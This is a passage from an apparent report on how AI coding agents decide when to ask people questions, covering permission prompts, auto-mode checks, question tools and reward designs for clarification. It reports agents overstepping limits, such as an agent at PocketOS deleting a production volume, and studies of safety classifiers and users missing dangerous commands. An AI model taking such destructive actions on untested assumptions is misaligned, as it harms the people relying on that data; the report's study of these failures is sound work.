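An agent can use the same approach with the shop_staging database. If it asks an engineer whether anything uses the database, the engineer will probably answer from memory. If the agent can't open the company's traffic monitoring but the engineer can, it could ask the engineer to look up which services connected in the past month and paste the list. This takes longer, but the answer comes from a current record, and the agent can read the list itself.

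### Asking the wrong person

In a company, the person who gave the agent its task often isn't the one who knows the answer to its question. Hsu and Lu (2026), in *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve*, measured how agents handle this. They took 18 customer-service tasks and changed only how the agent reached the information and tools. The agent either had the tools itself, worked through one assistant who had all of them, or worked through six simulated participants who each had some. It knew the six participants' names but not their roles.

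The average success rate across four models fell from 83% with direct access to 74% with one assistant and 45% with six participants. With six, agents sent 5.4 to 7.3 questions per run to someone who couldn't answer them, compared with 1.3 to 1.9 with one. GPT-5.2's success rate fell by 63 points between these two settings, while GPT-5.6 Sol's fell by only 11. With so few tasks, this difference between the models could be due to chance.

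In 72 of the 118 failed runs with six participants, the agent contacted the person who knew a missing fact but never got it. The data can't show whether the agent's question or the simulated participant's answer was at fault. The participants also never referred the agent to anyone else, whereas a real colleague who didn't know the answer might suggest someone else to ask. This probably made the test harder than many workplaces, although a real colleague might also guess instead of admitting ignorance.

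If an agent ends its question with "If you aren't sure, who would know?", a user who doesn't know the answer is more likely to name someone who does. The agent should also note how the person answering knows. "I run the billing service, and we moved off shop_staging in March" is much stronger evidence than "I don't think anyone uses it", but it covers only the billing service.

### Answers that go out of date

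Saving an answer spares people from answering the same question twice. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) describes a company chatbot that can't tell whether parental leave covers adoption. It sends the question to the human resources team and saves the reply for the next employee who asks. But if the company changes its policy, the chatbot will keep giving the old answer. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (2026) argues that people should help decide when to change or discard stored knowledge.

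The same can happen with a fact about a system. An engineer may correctly say on Monday that nothing uses shop_staging, but another team may connect a reporting service to it on Thursday. StateWise, which checks an agent's notes before the agent acts, could catch this if a read-only command reveals the new service. The agent should save the date of the answer, who gave it and exactly what they confirmed, so that it can later judge whether the answer still applies.

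Just before wiping the database, the agent should also repeat its quick checks. If it finds a new connection from a customer-facing service, it should stop and ask about it rather than rely on Monday's answer. An empty connection list doesn't show that the answer is still true, since the reporting service may connect only once a week. If several days have passed, the agent should ask the engineer whether anything has changed.

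## Question tools, permission prompts and the user's attention

Even a well-chosen question has to compete for the user's attention with permission prompts, which a coding agent can produce dozens of times a day. The two can look alike on the screen. Suppose an agent is ready to delete shop_staging, and the harness asks the user to allow this command:

`dropdb shop_staging`

A user who asked for a database to be deleted will naturally approve the command that deletes it. The command doesn't show whether customers depend on the database. PostgreSQL won't drop a database while another program is connected to it, but a monthly billing job will rarely be connected at that moment. By approving, the user confirms that the command matches the request, perhaps without thinking about billing.

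The question "Does any customer-facing service still use shop_staging?" makes the user think about the relevant fact. The user can also reply "I don't know", while a permission prompt usually offers only approval or refusal. Alexey Grigorev knew that his course site was live and still agreed to "terraform destroy", because nothing in the command showed what the new state file covered.

A harness could add the agent's assumption to the permission prompt, for example "Delete shop_staging? This assumes that no service uses it. I found only the nightly backup connecting to it." This would help only if users read these prompts.

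### How carefully people read permission prompts

Users accept nearly all permission prompts. Anthropic first reported an acceptance rate of 93% for Claude Code, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most prompts are probably for harmless commands, so a careful user would also accept most of them. The acceptance rate therefore can't show how many people notice a dangerous command.

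Anthropic tested this by comparing people's decisions with those of auto mode, an automatic check that blocks commands it classifies as too risky. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

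Testers refused 13.6% of the 1,053 dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone. Testers also became less careful over a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

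Anthropic was assessing its own product and published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers worked in a test environment with no data of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than developers at work. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in these sessions. In an earlier Anthropic test, the check blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions by the company's employees and missed 17% of the 52 real overeager actions Anthropic had collected. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it.

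Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain some of this gap.

In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests don't keep people safe, but points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Willison also wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate results on attacks that hide instructions in the material an agent reads.

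The experiment used commands that were obviously dangerous from their text. By contrast, "dropdb shop_staging" is harmless if nobody uses the database, so even an attentive reader can't judge it from the text alone. An automatic check can block it for being destructive, and Anthropic says Claude then usually finds a safer way or asks the user. But a user asked only to approve the deletion may still not think about who uses the database.

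Claude Code users reject 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of permission prompts. They may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the higher rate doesn't show that they would notice a false assumption. Still, they would probably examine the assumption "no service uses shop_staging" more closely in a plan than above the fortieth command they were asked to approve that day.

Many commands run without a permission prompt. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. If a user approves one "dropdb" command on a test database and then allows all of them, the agent can later delete the shop_staging database without asking.

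### How often Claude Code asks and users interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often Claude asked users questions in interactive Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. It counts by turn. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops, and the median was about 45 seconds. On the most complex tasks, Anthropic's chart shows Claude asking for clarification in 16.4% of turns and users interrupting in 7.1%. Claude asked more than twice as often on these tasks as on the simplest ones.

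Claude also classified a sample of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions by their cause. The table shows the most common reasons.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical background it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostic information | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
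| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

None of these categories is limited to facts about the environment that only a person knows. Some of the diagnostic information is probably of this kind, such as a user's report of what appears on a device that Claude can't see. The largest group of interruptions, nearly a third of the total, is more informative because in these the user supplied context or a correction that Claude didn't have. In some of those cases Claude could have asked first, and in others it could have found the information in the code.

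The rates don't measure whether Claude asked the right questions. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as plan mode may affect how often it asks. The rates also leave out questions Claude should have asked but didn't. If Claude deletes a database it wrongly assumes is unused, the turn looks like any other completed turn unless the user interrupts.

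Experienced users approved actions automatically more often than new users, but they also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic concludes that they have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. Watching works for a long code change, which a user can stop halfway, but the deletion at PocketOS took about nine seconds, which left little time to step in.

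### Testing clarification and approval separately

*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents know when to ask for information and when to ask for approval. Its tasks are adapted from AppWorld, the simulation of everyday apps that the ACCORD experiments used. In some tasks, the request is ambiguous. For example, the user wants to return a shirt but has bought several. In others, the agent should get confirmation before it acts, for example because a price has risen. In a third kind, the request is impossible, and the agent should tell the user so and find out what they want instead.

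There are 102 tasks of each type, and 210 more that combine types. A simulated user answers questions from a prepared list. If the agent asks anything else, the user tells it to decide for itself. An agent succeeds only if it asks every question on the list and leaves the apps in the right state. The table shows success rates for agents that act by writing short programs.

| Model | Clarification | Approval | Impossible request |
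|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.0% | 60.8% | 61.8% |
| GLM 5.1 | 36.3% | 66.7% | 51.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 33.3% | 67.7% | 55.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 28.4% | 50.0% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 25.5% | 48.0% | 34.3% |

Every model in the table did better on tasks that needed approval than on tasks that needed clarification, and Qwen's rate was twice as high. The approval tasks may be easier because the user can specify in advance when the agent should check. An agent that reliably asks for approval may therefore still fail to notice missing information. These models date from the first half of 2026, so newer ones may do better.

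One of the approval tasks shows why the content of an approval request matters. The user asks the agent to buy some items for the user's brother, who has sent money for them, but the amount doesn't match the total price. If the agent points this out, the user checks with the brother and learns that he forgot to mention a paper shredder. A bare request to approve the order would probably not have revealed the missing item, since the order matched what the user had asked for.

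The missing information accounted for much of the difficulty. GPT-5.5 completed 78.1% of all tasks when it had the user's answers from the start and 12.8% when the user refused to supply them. When it had to ask, it completed 41.8%, although this figure uses a stricter score that also counts the questions. Some agents asked more questions than others and still did worse. Chen and colleagues also saw agents put several questions in one message and then match the answers to the wrong questions.

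### How a question reaches the user

An agent can ask a question in an ordinary message, which ends its turn. Many harnesses also provide a dedicated question tool, such as AskUserQuestion in Claude Code. According to Anthropic's guide for developers who build applications on the same software, a call to this tool pauses the run while the application shows the question to the user. The model then receives the answer and continues. Permission requests arrive through the same mechanism, so an application has to check which kind of request it has received and display it accordingly.

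Each call can contain one to four questions, with two to four suggested answers each. A question about a fact needs more options than "yes" and "no", because a user who doesn't know may pick whichever seems more likely. The agent can offer "I don't know" as an option, and the developer can add a field where the user types a different answer.

An agent can't use AskUserQuestion if the developer gives it a fixed list of tools that omits it, perhaps because the agent is only supposed to read files. Subagents, which the main agent starts to handle part of a job, can't use it either. A subagent that finds an unexplained database therefore has to report the gap to the main agent, which can then ask the user. In the earlier experiments, the same model asked far more often in one harness than in another.

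OpenAI's Codex has a similar tool, request_user_input. Daniel Vaughan's *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (2026), a summary of code changes in test versions from September, describes how the agent can keep working while its questions wait in a queue. The user sees a count of pending questions and can answer them, skip them or return to them later. This is useful when the agent has other work to do, such as clearing out temporary files elsewhere while it waits for an answer about shop_staging. But a pending question doesn't block later commands, so the agent must not delete the database before the answer arrives.

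Outside services that an agent uses can also ask the user for information. Many agents connect to these services through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting models to tools. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2025) describes how a service can pause its work and send a request for information, which the harness passes on to the user. The harness has to show which service is asking and let the user decline. The service must send the user to a web page to enter passwords or access tokens, and must not request them through an ordinary form.

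This could help with facts that the service has on record but the agent hasn't looked up. A database host could respond to a deletion request with "Three services connected to this volume today. Which environment do you think it belongs to?" A user who replies "staging" reveals the mistake before any data is lost. But the host can't supply facts it has no record of, such as a partner company's plan to run a report next month.

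### When nobody answers

A question that pauses the run can waste hours if the user has walked away. In early July 2026, Claude Code began answering its own questions when the user didn't respond within 60 seconds. Timonweb's *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* (2026) is a first-hand account by a developer who thought for a few moments about which approach to choose and found that the agent had already picked one and started work. This happened three times before the developer learned it was a new feature.

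Anthropic later changed the default so that questions wait for an answer unless the user turns on a time limit. Thariq, the Anthropic engineer who built the question tool, explained afterwards in an online discussion that he had added the time limit because questions were unexpectedly blocking long jobs. He said he hadn't originally intended the tool as a safety gate, but some users had come to rely on it as one. He also said the time limit should have been optional and announced. Another developer in the discussion sympathized with the aim, having left projects to run for hours and returned to find an unanswered question from near the start.

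Other products have had similar problems. *Codex Auto-Answers Questions* (Mercer, 2026) describes an optional timer that could let Codex proceed after 60 seconds. In *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, a Cursor user reported that a time limit could expire while they were typing an answer and discard what they had written.

A time limit does little harm when the question is about a preference the user can change later, such as a file format. But if the user doesn't answer a question about whether a database is live, the agent still doesn't know, so wiping shop_staging at that point is as risky as wiping it without asking. A harness with a time limit should therefore let the agent attach a safe default to each question, such as "If I don't hear from you, I'll leave the database alone and finish the rest."

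For longer waits, Anthropic's guide describes how an application can save the session, shut down and resume when the answer arrives. A scheduled overnight job may have no user to ask. Daniel Vaughan suggests telling an agent in such a job to choose the most conservative interpretation and note the decision. For a deletion, this means skipping it and recording what someone needs to confirm. The instruction has to say this explicitly, because an agent might otherwise consider it conservative to finish the job as requested.

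### What interruptions cost people

The worked example assumed that a question takes 25 minutes of an engineer's time, even if the reply is one word. In *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, Iqbal and Horvitz (2007) found similar delays when they logged how 27 people used their computers over two weeks. When an email or instant message drew people away from a task, they spent nearly 10 minutes on average on the interruption and another 10 to 15 minutes returning to focused work, partly because they often looked at other things on the way. An agent's question might take less time if the engineer can answer it without opening another program.

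Interruptions can cause stress as well as lost time. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008), 48 people answered emails in a simulated office job. Those who were interrupted finished faster, with no measurable loss of quality, but reported more stress, frustration and time pressure. Interruptions about the task were no easier on them than unrelated ones. A company that measures only output could therefore miss the stress caused by an agent that asks too many questions.

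Studies of coding assistants suggest that timing and presentation affect how programmers respond to unrequested help. In *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), 18 programmers used three versions of an assistant. They worked more efficiently when it offered help without being asked, but it also disrupted their work. The disruption was smaller when the assistant showed what it was doing and which part of the code it was looking at. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), 15 professional developers used an assistant that offered suggestions during five days of ordinary work. They engaged with 52% of the suggestions that came at a natural break, such as just after saving a set of changes, but dismissed 62% of those that came in the middle of a task.

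Both studies were small and covered offers of help, which a developer can ignore without blocking the agent. Their results still suggest that an agent should hold a question until a natural break if the risky step can wait. It can also ask several questions together if it tracks which answer belongs to which question. But the user could overlook a question about the live database in a batch about file names and colors, so that question should come first.

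Permission prompts also use up the user's attention. Claude classified only 0.8% of actions on Anthropic's public API as irreversible. If a harness required approval for every action, nearly all of its prompts would therefore concern steps that could be undone. However, Claude based these classifications on what it could see, so it may have counted a deletion as reversible when the backup no longer existed.

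### Making the fact visible

A company can avoid many questions by recording the facts where its agents will look. Cloud hosts let customers attach labels to databases and servers. If shop_staging is labeled "environment: production", an agent can find out with one read-only call that customers depend on it. Labels are more useful if they also list the services that use the database, the date when someone last checked, and the team responsible, so the agent knows whom to ask when something doesn't fit.

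Labels go out of date, just as names do. A team that moved customers onto shop_staging without renaming it might not have changed the label either. If the database has no label, the agent still has to find out whether it is live.

Separate credentials protect a system even when the agent guesses wrong. With a token that worked only for staging, the agent at PocketOS could not have deleted the production volume. Willison more generally favors running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. But the protection depends on how well the company has divided its systems. A staging login would still let an agent wipe shop_staging, because the company has filed a live database under staging.

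Git hosting services such as GitHub let a team protect a branch, so that the server rejects any attempt to delete it or overwrite its history. The agent can't destroy a protected branch, so it doesn't need to know whether a colleague builds the weekly release from it. An unprotected branch may still have other users. Cloud hosts offer a similar setting that stops anyone from deleting a database until someone turns it off. An agent with an administrator's credentials may be able to turn it off, so the protection works best when the agent's login can't change it.

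Project notes can hold facts that no setting or label records. Many coding agents read a file of standing instructions, often called AGENTS.md, at the start of each session. A line such as "The folder archive-2019 is the only copy of the old invoices; ask the finance team before moving it" saves every later agent from having to notice that this information is missing and find the right person to ask. The file should be short, because an agent can overlook one line among hundreds. Facts that change often belong in a system the agent can query.

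The best time to write such a note is right after someone answers a question. If an engineer tells an agent that the billing service still uses shop_staging, the agent can propose a dated line for the notes, or a corrected label, and ask the engineer to approve it.

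## Training and prompting agents to ask

Labels and notes reduce the number of facts an agent has to ask about, but no company records everything. Whether an agent asks about the rest depends partly on its training and its prompt.

### Why ordinary training can discourage questions

Much of an agent's training is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. In coding tasks, the program usually runs tests on the finished code.

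Elfeki and colleagues argue that scoring agents only on their results rewards guessing. The best-known coding and database tests come with complete instructions, so asking a question can't improve an agent's score. If a requirement is missing, an agent that guesses it correctly scores as well as one that asks. They add that current training doesn't penalize an agent for confidently solving the wrong problem.

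Suppose a training program gives an agent 1 point for wiping an unused database and 0 for anything else, and 3% of the databases are live. Wiping without asking earns 0.97 points on average. Asking the engineer first also earns 0.97, because the agent gets nothing for the live databases it leaves alone, so any penalty for extra steps would make asking the lower-scoring choice. Wiping a live database also scores the same as leaving a job undone, although in the earlier example the wipe lost people 6,000 minutes and the undone job lost them 60.

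In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) describe how models trained on rated examples of questions learn to ask safe, generic ones, because the ratings tend to reward fluent wording rather than how much the answer would help.

### Training on HiL-Bench

Elfeki and colleagues tested whether a different reward would help. They trained Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on tasks from HiL-Bench. Ask-F1, their combined score for precision and recall, was hard to use directly because the agent would receive it only once, at the end of a task. They replaced it with a reward that responds to every question:

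reward = 0.3 × (questions that hit a gap) − 0.1 × (questions that miss) + (gaps found ÷ gaps in the task)

A question about a gap the agent has already resolved counts as a miss. If a task has four gaps and the agent asks five questions, three of which hit, it earns 0.9 − 0.2 + 0.75 = 1.45. If it asks nothing, it earns 0. If it asks 50 questions to find all four gaps, it earns 1.2 − 4.6 + 1 = −2.4.

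The researchers trained one version of the model on 120 database tasks and another on 120 coding tasks, then tested both on the 30 remaining tasks of each kind. On the kind of task it was trained on, each version asked more precise questions, found more of the gaps and solved more tasks. Each version also asked better questions on the other kind of task, though these gains were smaller. The reward did not depend on solving the task, so the higher success rate probably came from the better questions.

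Elfeki and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general ability to detect uncertainty it cannot resolve. The transfer between domains supports this, but both domains offered the same ask_human tool, and every task had several gaps. The model may partly have learned that tasks in this harness always have missing information. Its precision also improved, so it wasn't just asking more often. But the test included no tasks with complete information, so it can't show whether the model would refrain from asking when nothing was missing. The test also had only 30 tasks, so each one changes the success rate by 3.3 points.

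### Rewarding a question for what the answer reveals

HiL-Bench's reward needs a prepared list of gaps. Deng and colleagues' method, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, needs only a description of what the user really wants. A small model called the clarifier watches an agent handle requests to a simulated shop. After each tool call, it either asks the user a question or stays silent. Its reward is the information gain, which measures how much the exchange raises the probability the model gives to the user's true goal:

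reward = [log P(goal | history, question, answer) − log P(goal | history)] ÷ L

L is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the goal's description. The reward is zero if the agent asks nothing, and it can be negative if the agent asks a useless question, because the extra text may distract the model and make the true goal seem less likely. By step 200 of training, the average reward was about 0.15, which means an exchange made each token of the goal about 16% more likely on average.

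During training, the simulated user answered only specific, relevant questions, so generic ones received little reward. At each point in a conversation, the clarifier generated several possible questions, and training favored those with rewards above the group's average.

Deng and colleagues trained a clarifier with 1.7 billion parameters on 500 recorded shop conversations. They tested it on 115 new shop tasks and 50 tasks from an airline domain it had not trained on. The table shows average results with Qwen3-8B as the agent.

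| Clarifier | Tasks completed | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4% | 0 |
| Untrained | 14.9% | 4.2 |
| Trained on a language model's ratings of its questions | 13.2% | 2.9 |
| Trained on information gain | 17.8% | 1.3 |
| None, but the agent knows the full goal | 18.0% | 0 |

With the clarifier trained on information gain, the agent did almost as well as when it was given the full goal. Across five agents, the clarifier raised average success from 23.6% to 27.3% with 1.2 questions per task. The gain was larger on the airline tasks (5.4 points) than on the shop tasks (1.4 points), but the airline gain amounts to fewer than three of 50 tasks. The agents were also much weaker than current ones.

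This reward would not teach an agent to ask whether shop_staging is live, because the engineer's answer wouldn't clarify the user's goal, which is to wipe an unused database. The answer would only establish whether wiping this database would be a mistake.

Li and colleagues, who divided uncertainty into a user side and a world side, extended the method to cover facts about the world. Their system generates several interpretations of the user's goal and estimates how likely each next action is under each one. It then calculates:

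user-side uncertainty = H(average of the distributions) − average of H(each distribution)

world-side uncertainty = average of H(each distribution)

H is entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. Suppose a customer wants a "later" flight. If one interpretation clearly points to the noon flight and another to the evening flight, all the uncertainty is on the user side, so the system asks the customer. If every interpretation leaves the system equally unsure between the same two flights, all the uncertainty is on the world side, so it queries a second model with read-only tools. The method rewards a question to the user for making the goal more predictable, and a tool query for making the correct next action more predictable.

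This system completed 28.2% of the same shop and airline tasks, 4.6 points more than the best earlier method, and took about two fewer steps. But it would handle shop_staging badly. The request there is clear, but the agent is unsure whether to wipe the database. Because this uncertainty is about the world, the system would query its tools, which can't resolve it. The method never rewards a question to a person for identifying the right action, as it would need to when only a person knows the relevant fact.

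*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* describes a reward that comes closer to this. It compares the probability a model assigns to the correct final answer with and without the user's reply in the history. This model is separate from the agent and stays fixed during training, so the scoring standard doesn't change as the agent learns. The paper uses the reward for question answering. A developer could adapt it to actions by replacing the correct answer with the correct action, such as leaving shop_staging alone.

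### Measuring uncertainty in tool calls

Another approach ignores the wording of the conversation and looks at the tool call the agent is about to make. Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, use the parameters a tool requires, such as a file name or a date. Their system, SAGE, lists the calls that fit the request, estimates the probability of each, and scores every possible question:

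score(q) = expected probability of the best call after the answer − probability of the best call now − λ × (times the agent has already asked about the same parameters)

The first two terms are a version of the value of information. If a user asks the agent to delete a branch and four are equally likely, the agent's best guess has a 25% chance of being right. An answer would raise this to 100%, so the question scores 0.75. Asking about the same parameter again lowers the score by λ, which Suri and colleagues set at 0.5. The agent stops asking when the best remaining question scores less than a tenth of the probability of the best call.

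SAGE was tested with GPT-4o on requests about documents, cars, stocks, travel and files. The table shows the share of tool calls with the right parameters and the number of questions per task.

| Method | Incomplete requests | Questions | Complete requests | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with a question tool | 42.9% | 2.68 | 61.2% | 2.15 |
| The same, with details of each tool's parameters | 55.7% | 2.56 | 68.1% | 2.10 |
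| SAGE | 59.7% | 1.39 | 71.7% | 1.08 |

SAGE did better than the other methods while asking about half as many questions. The penalty for repetition accounted for part of the reduction, since raising its weight, λ, from 0 to 0.5 cut questions by 18% to 27% and changed the quality of the calls by less than 3%. But SAGE still asked about one question per task when the request was already complete.

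Suri and colleagues also used these probabilities as a training reward. They trained two small Qwen models on about 9,000 examples in which the model had to call a tool, ask a question, answer directly or decline. They multiplied the ordinary reward for a tool call by the probability of the best call, and the reward for a question by one minus that probability. If the best call is 90% likely, a correct call earns 90% of the ordinary reward, while a question earns at most 10%.

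Accuracy rose from 36.5% to 65.2% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 36.7% to 62.9% for the 7-billion-parameter model. Training with the ordinary reward raised the larger model's accuracy only to 45.1%. These figures come from the best of three training runs, so a typical run would probably have gained less.

SAGE treats a call as certain once the agent knows every parameter. The only parameter in the command `dropdb shop_staging` is the database's name, which the user has supplied, so SAGE would run the command without asking. The prompting method in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has a similar limitation. Before each action, the agent rates its uncertainty about the request separately from its confidence in the action. A rating of 0 means that the goal specifies every parameter, as the request to wipe shop_staging does.

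A developer could make the missing fact a required parameter of the tool. For example, the deletion tool could require the agent to state which services use the database and how it knows. An agent with no evidence would then have an empty field that it could ask the user about. The harness would also have to check where the agent got its answer, because, as Suri and colleagues note, models often invent values for missing parameters.

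### A separate agent that looks for gaps

An agent in the middle of a task has an obvious next step, which may be one reason it doesn't stop to ask. In *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026), one agent explores and edits the code, while a separate agent follows its actions and looks for signs that the instructions are incomplete. The experiment used incomplete versions of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified. The results below are the share of problems solved, as summarized on Daniel Vaughan's site in *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026).

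| Setup | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 54.8% | – |
| One agent that can ask | 61.2% | 61.6% |
| Separate agent looks for gaps | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| Complete instructions | 70.4% | 72.8% |

With Claude, the separate agent recovered nearly all the success lost to incomplete instructions. Questions also came earlier, with 85% in the early and middle stages of the work. The single agent asked 44% of its questions late, when it had probably already committed to an approach.

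The two-agent version of Claude asked questions on 68.8% of the tasks. It solved 76.9% of the others, about the same as Claude did on them when it couldn't ask (77.6%), so it lost almost nothing by not asking. These figures imply that Claude would have solved about 44% of the tasks where the system asked if it had not been able to ask, compared with 66% when it did, so the system was good at finding the tasks where answers helped.

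It is less clear whether the system was responding to missing information or to difficulty. The paper reports that it asked questions mostly on the more complex problems, but every problem was incomplete, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Models have also memorized many SWE-bench Verified problems, as Elfeki and colleagues point out, and an agent that remembers a problem may not need the missing details.

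The distinction matters for deletions because wiping a database is easy, requiring only one command that runs without errors. A system that asks mainly when a task is difficult would be unlikely to ask about shop_staging. A developer could test for this with hard tasks that are fully specified and easy tasks that depend on a fact only a human knows.

### What developers say they aim for

Anthropic says it trains Claude in ambiguous situations and reinforces pausing instead of assuming. Claude's constitution, a document that shapes its training, also favors "raising concerns, seeking clarification, or declining to proceed" over acting on assumptions. Anthropic adds that an agent loses most of the autonomy that makes it useful if it stops at every possible question.

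Anthropic gives the example of Claude submitting receipts from a business trip. The expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly limit. Claude recognizes that it lacks the limit and any other rules that apply, so it asks whether to get the expense policy from the shared drive. Because the limit is on record, Claude is asking permission to look it up. Anthropic describes the gaps that only a user can fill as questions of preference or intent, and doesn't mention facts such as whether a database has customers.

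Anthropic found that Claude checks in with users about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, and cites this as evidence that the training works. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, because any model would have more to ask about on complex tasks. A better test would compare the same model with and without the training scenarios.

Claude models have improved on HiL-Bench, the test by Elfeki and colleagues. On its leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.3%, Opus 4.7 41.7%, Opus 4.8 35.3%, Opus 5 57.0% and Opus 5.5 59.0%. The margins of error are about 5.5 points, so the dip at Opus 4.8 may be due to chance, but the rise after it is too large to be. It is unclear from the scores how much of the rise came from training Claude to pause, since the newer models are also better at the work itself. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no rigorous standard way to compare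 how reliably agents express uncertainty.

OpenAI's instructions for Codex's planning mode also encourage questions. Codex rarely asked questions on HiL-Bench tasks under its default settings, where those instructions may not apply.

Companies can add their own standing instructions. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* suggests telling an agent to ask when a task doesn't specify the operating system or required software, or mentions a service that isn't in the repository. Its suggested instructions also tell the agent not to guess, because guesses fail 91% of the time on ambiguous tasks. That figure comes from programming problems with ambiguous instructions and doesn't apply to every missing fact. In the worked example, a guess that shop_staging is unused would be right 97% of the time, but the agent should still ask or take a snapshot.

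An instruction about deletions should therefore be based on the possible damage, not on how often guesses fail. For example, it could read: "Before deleting a file, branch or database you did not create, find out who uses it. If your tools can't show this, ask. If nobody answers, leave it alone." This wording also covers an unfamiliar branch that the agent finds during other work, which a rule about unclear requests might not.

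### Whether rewards for questions produce needless ones

An agent that is rewarded for asking might learn to ask too much, and HiL-Bench's reward could allow this. In a task with four gaps, finding a new one adds 0.3 for the question and 0.25 for coverage, while a miss loses 0.1. Asking therefore raises the expected reward if the question has more than about a 15% chance of finding a new gap. Elfeki and colleagues chose the small penalty to encourage the model to explore. With a penalty of 0.55, the chance would have to be more than 50%.

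Training has mostly made questions more selective. Precision rose in the HiL-Bench experiment, and information-gain training cut the clarifier's questions from 4.2 to 1.3 per task while raising success. Deng and colleagues also varied how many questions the clarifier could ask. Success rose from about 15% with no questions to more than 21% at a moderate limit, then leveled off or fell at higher limits. They think the extra conversation distracted the agent, so needless questions may worsen the agent's work as well as annoy the user.

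The number of questions also depends on the model. In the two-agent version of *Ask or Assume?*, Kimi K2.6 asked questions on 87% of tasks. It averaged 8.7 questions on the tasks where it asked any, compared with 3.1 for Claude. Over 100 tasks, Kimi asked about 760 questions and Claude about 210, yet both solved 69.4% of tasks. Prompts can also have uneven effects. When encouraged to ask, Llama 3.1 70B asked about nearly every report that was already complete.

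Training data can discourage needless questions by including cases where the agent should act. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tells the people or models labeling its examples not to default to a question out of caution. The right label is to answer or call the tool if the agent already has enough information, and that the agent can't do the task if no realistic reply from the user would help.

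Deciding which questions to label as needless is harder when the answer usually confirms the agent's guess, as it does for 97 of 100 databases in the worked example. A developer who labeled those 97 questions as needless would train the agent to stop asking, even though asking saves time overall. The label should depend on what the agent knew when it asked, not on the reply it got.

A reward could instead count the losses directly, with 25 minutes for each question and 6,000 minutes for wiping a live database. Over many attempts, this would favor asking over wiping without asking. But if training compares 20 attempts at a time, each with a different database, there is a 54% chance that none of the 20 databases is live, in which case wiping without asking scores best.

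The developer could make live databases more common in training, so that the agent experiences the loss more often. The agent might then overestimate how common they are in real work. This would do little harm in the worked example, where asking is worthwhile over a wide range of probabilities. But where a wrong guess loses only a few minutes, the same overestimate could lead the agent to ask many questions that aren't worth asking.
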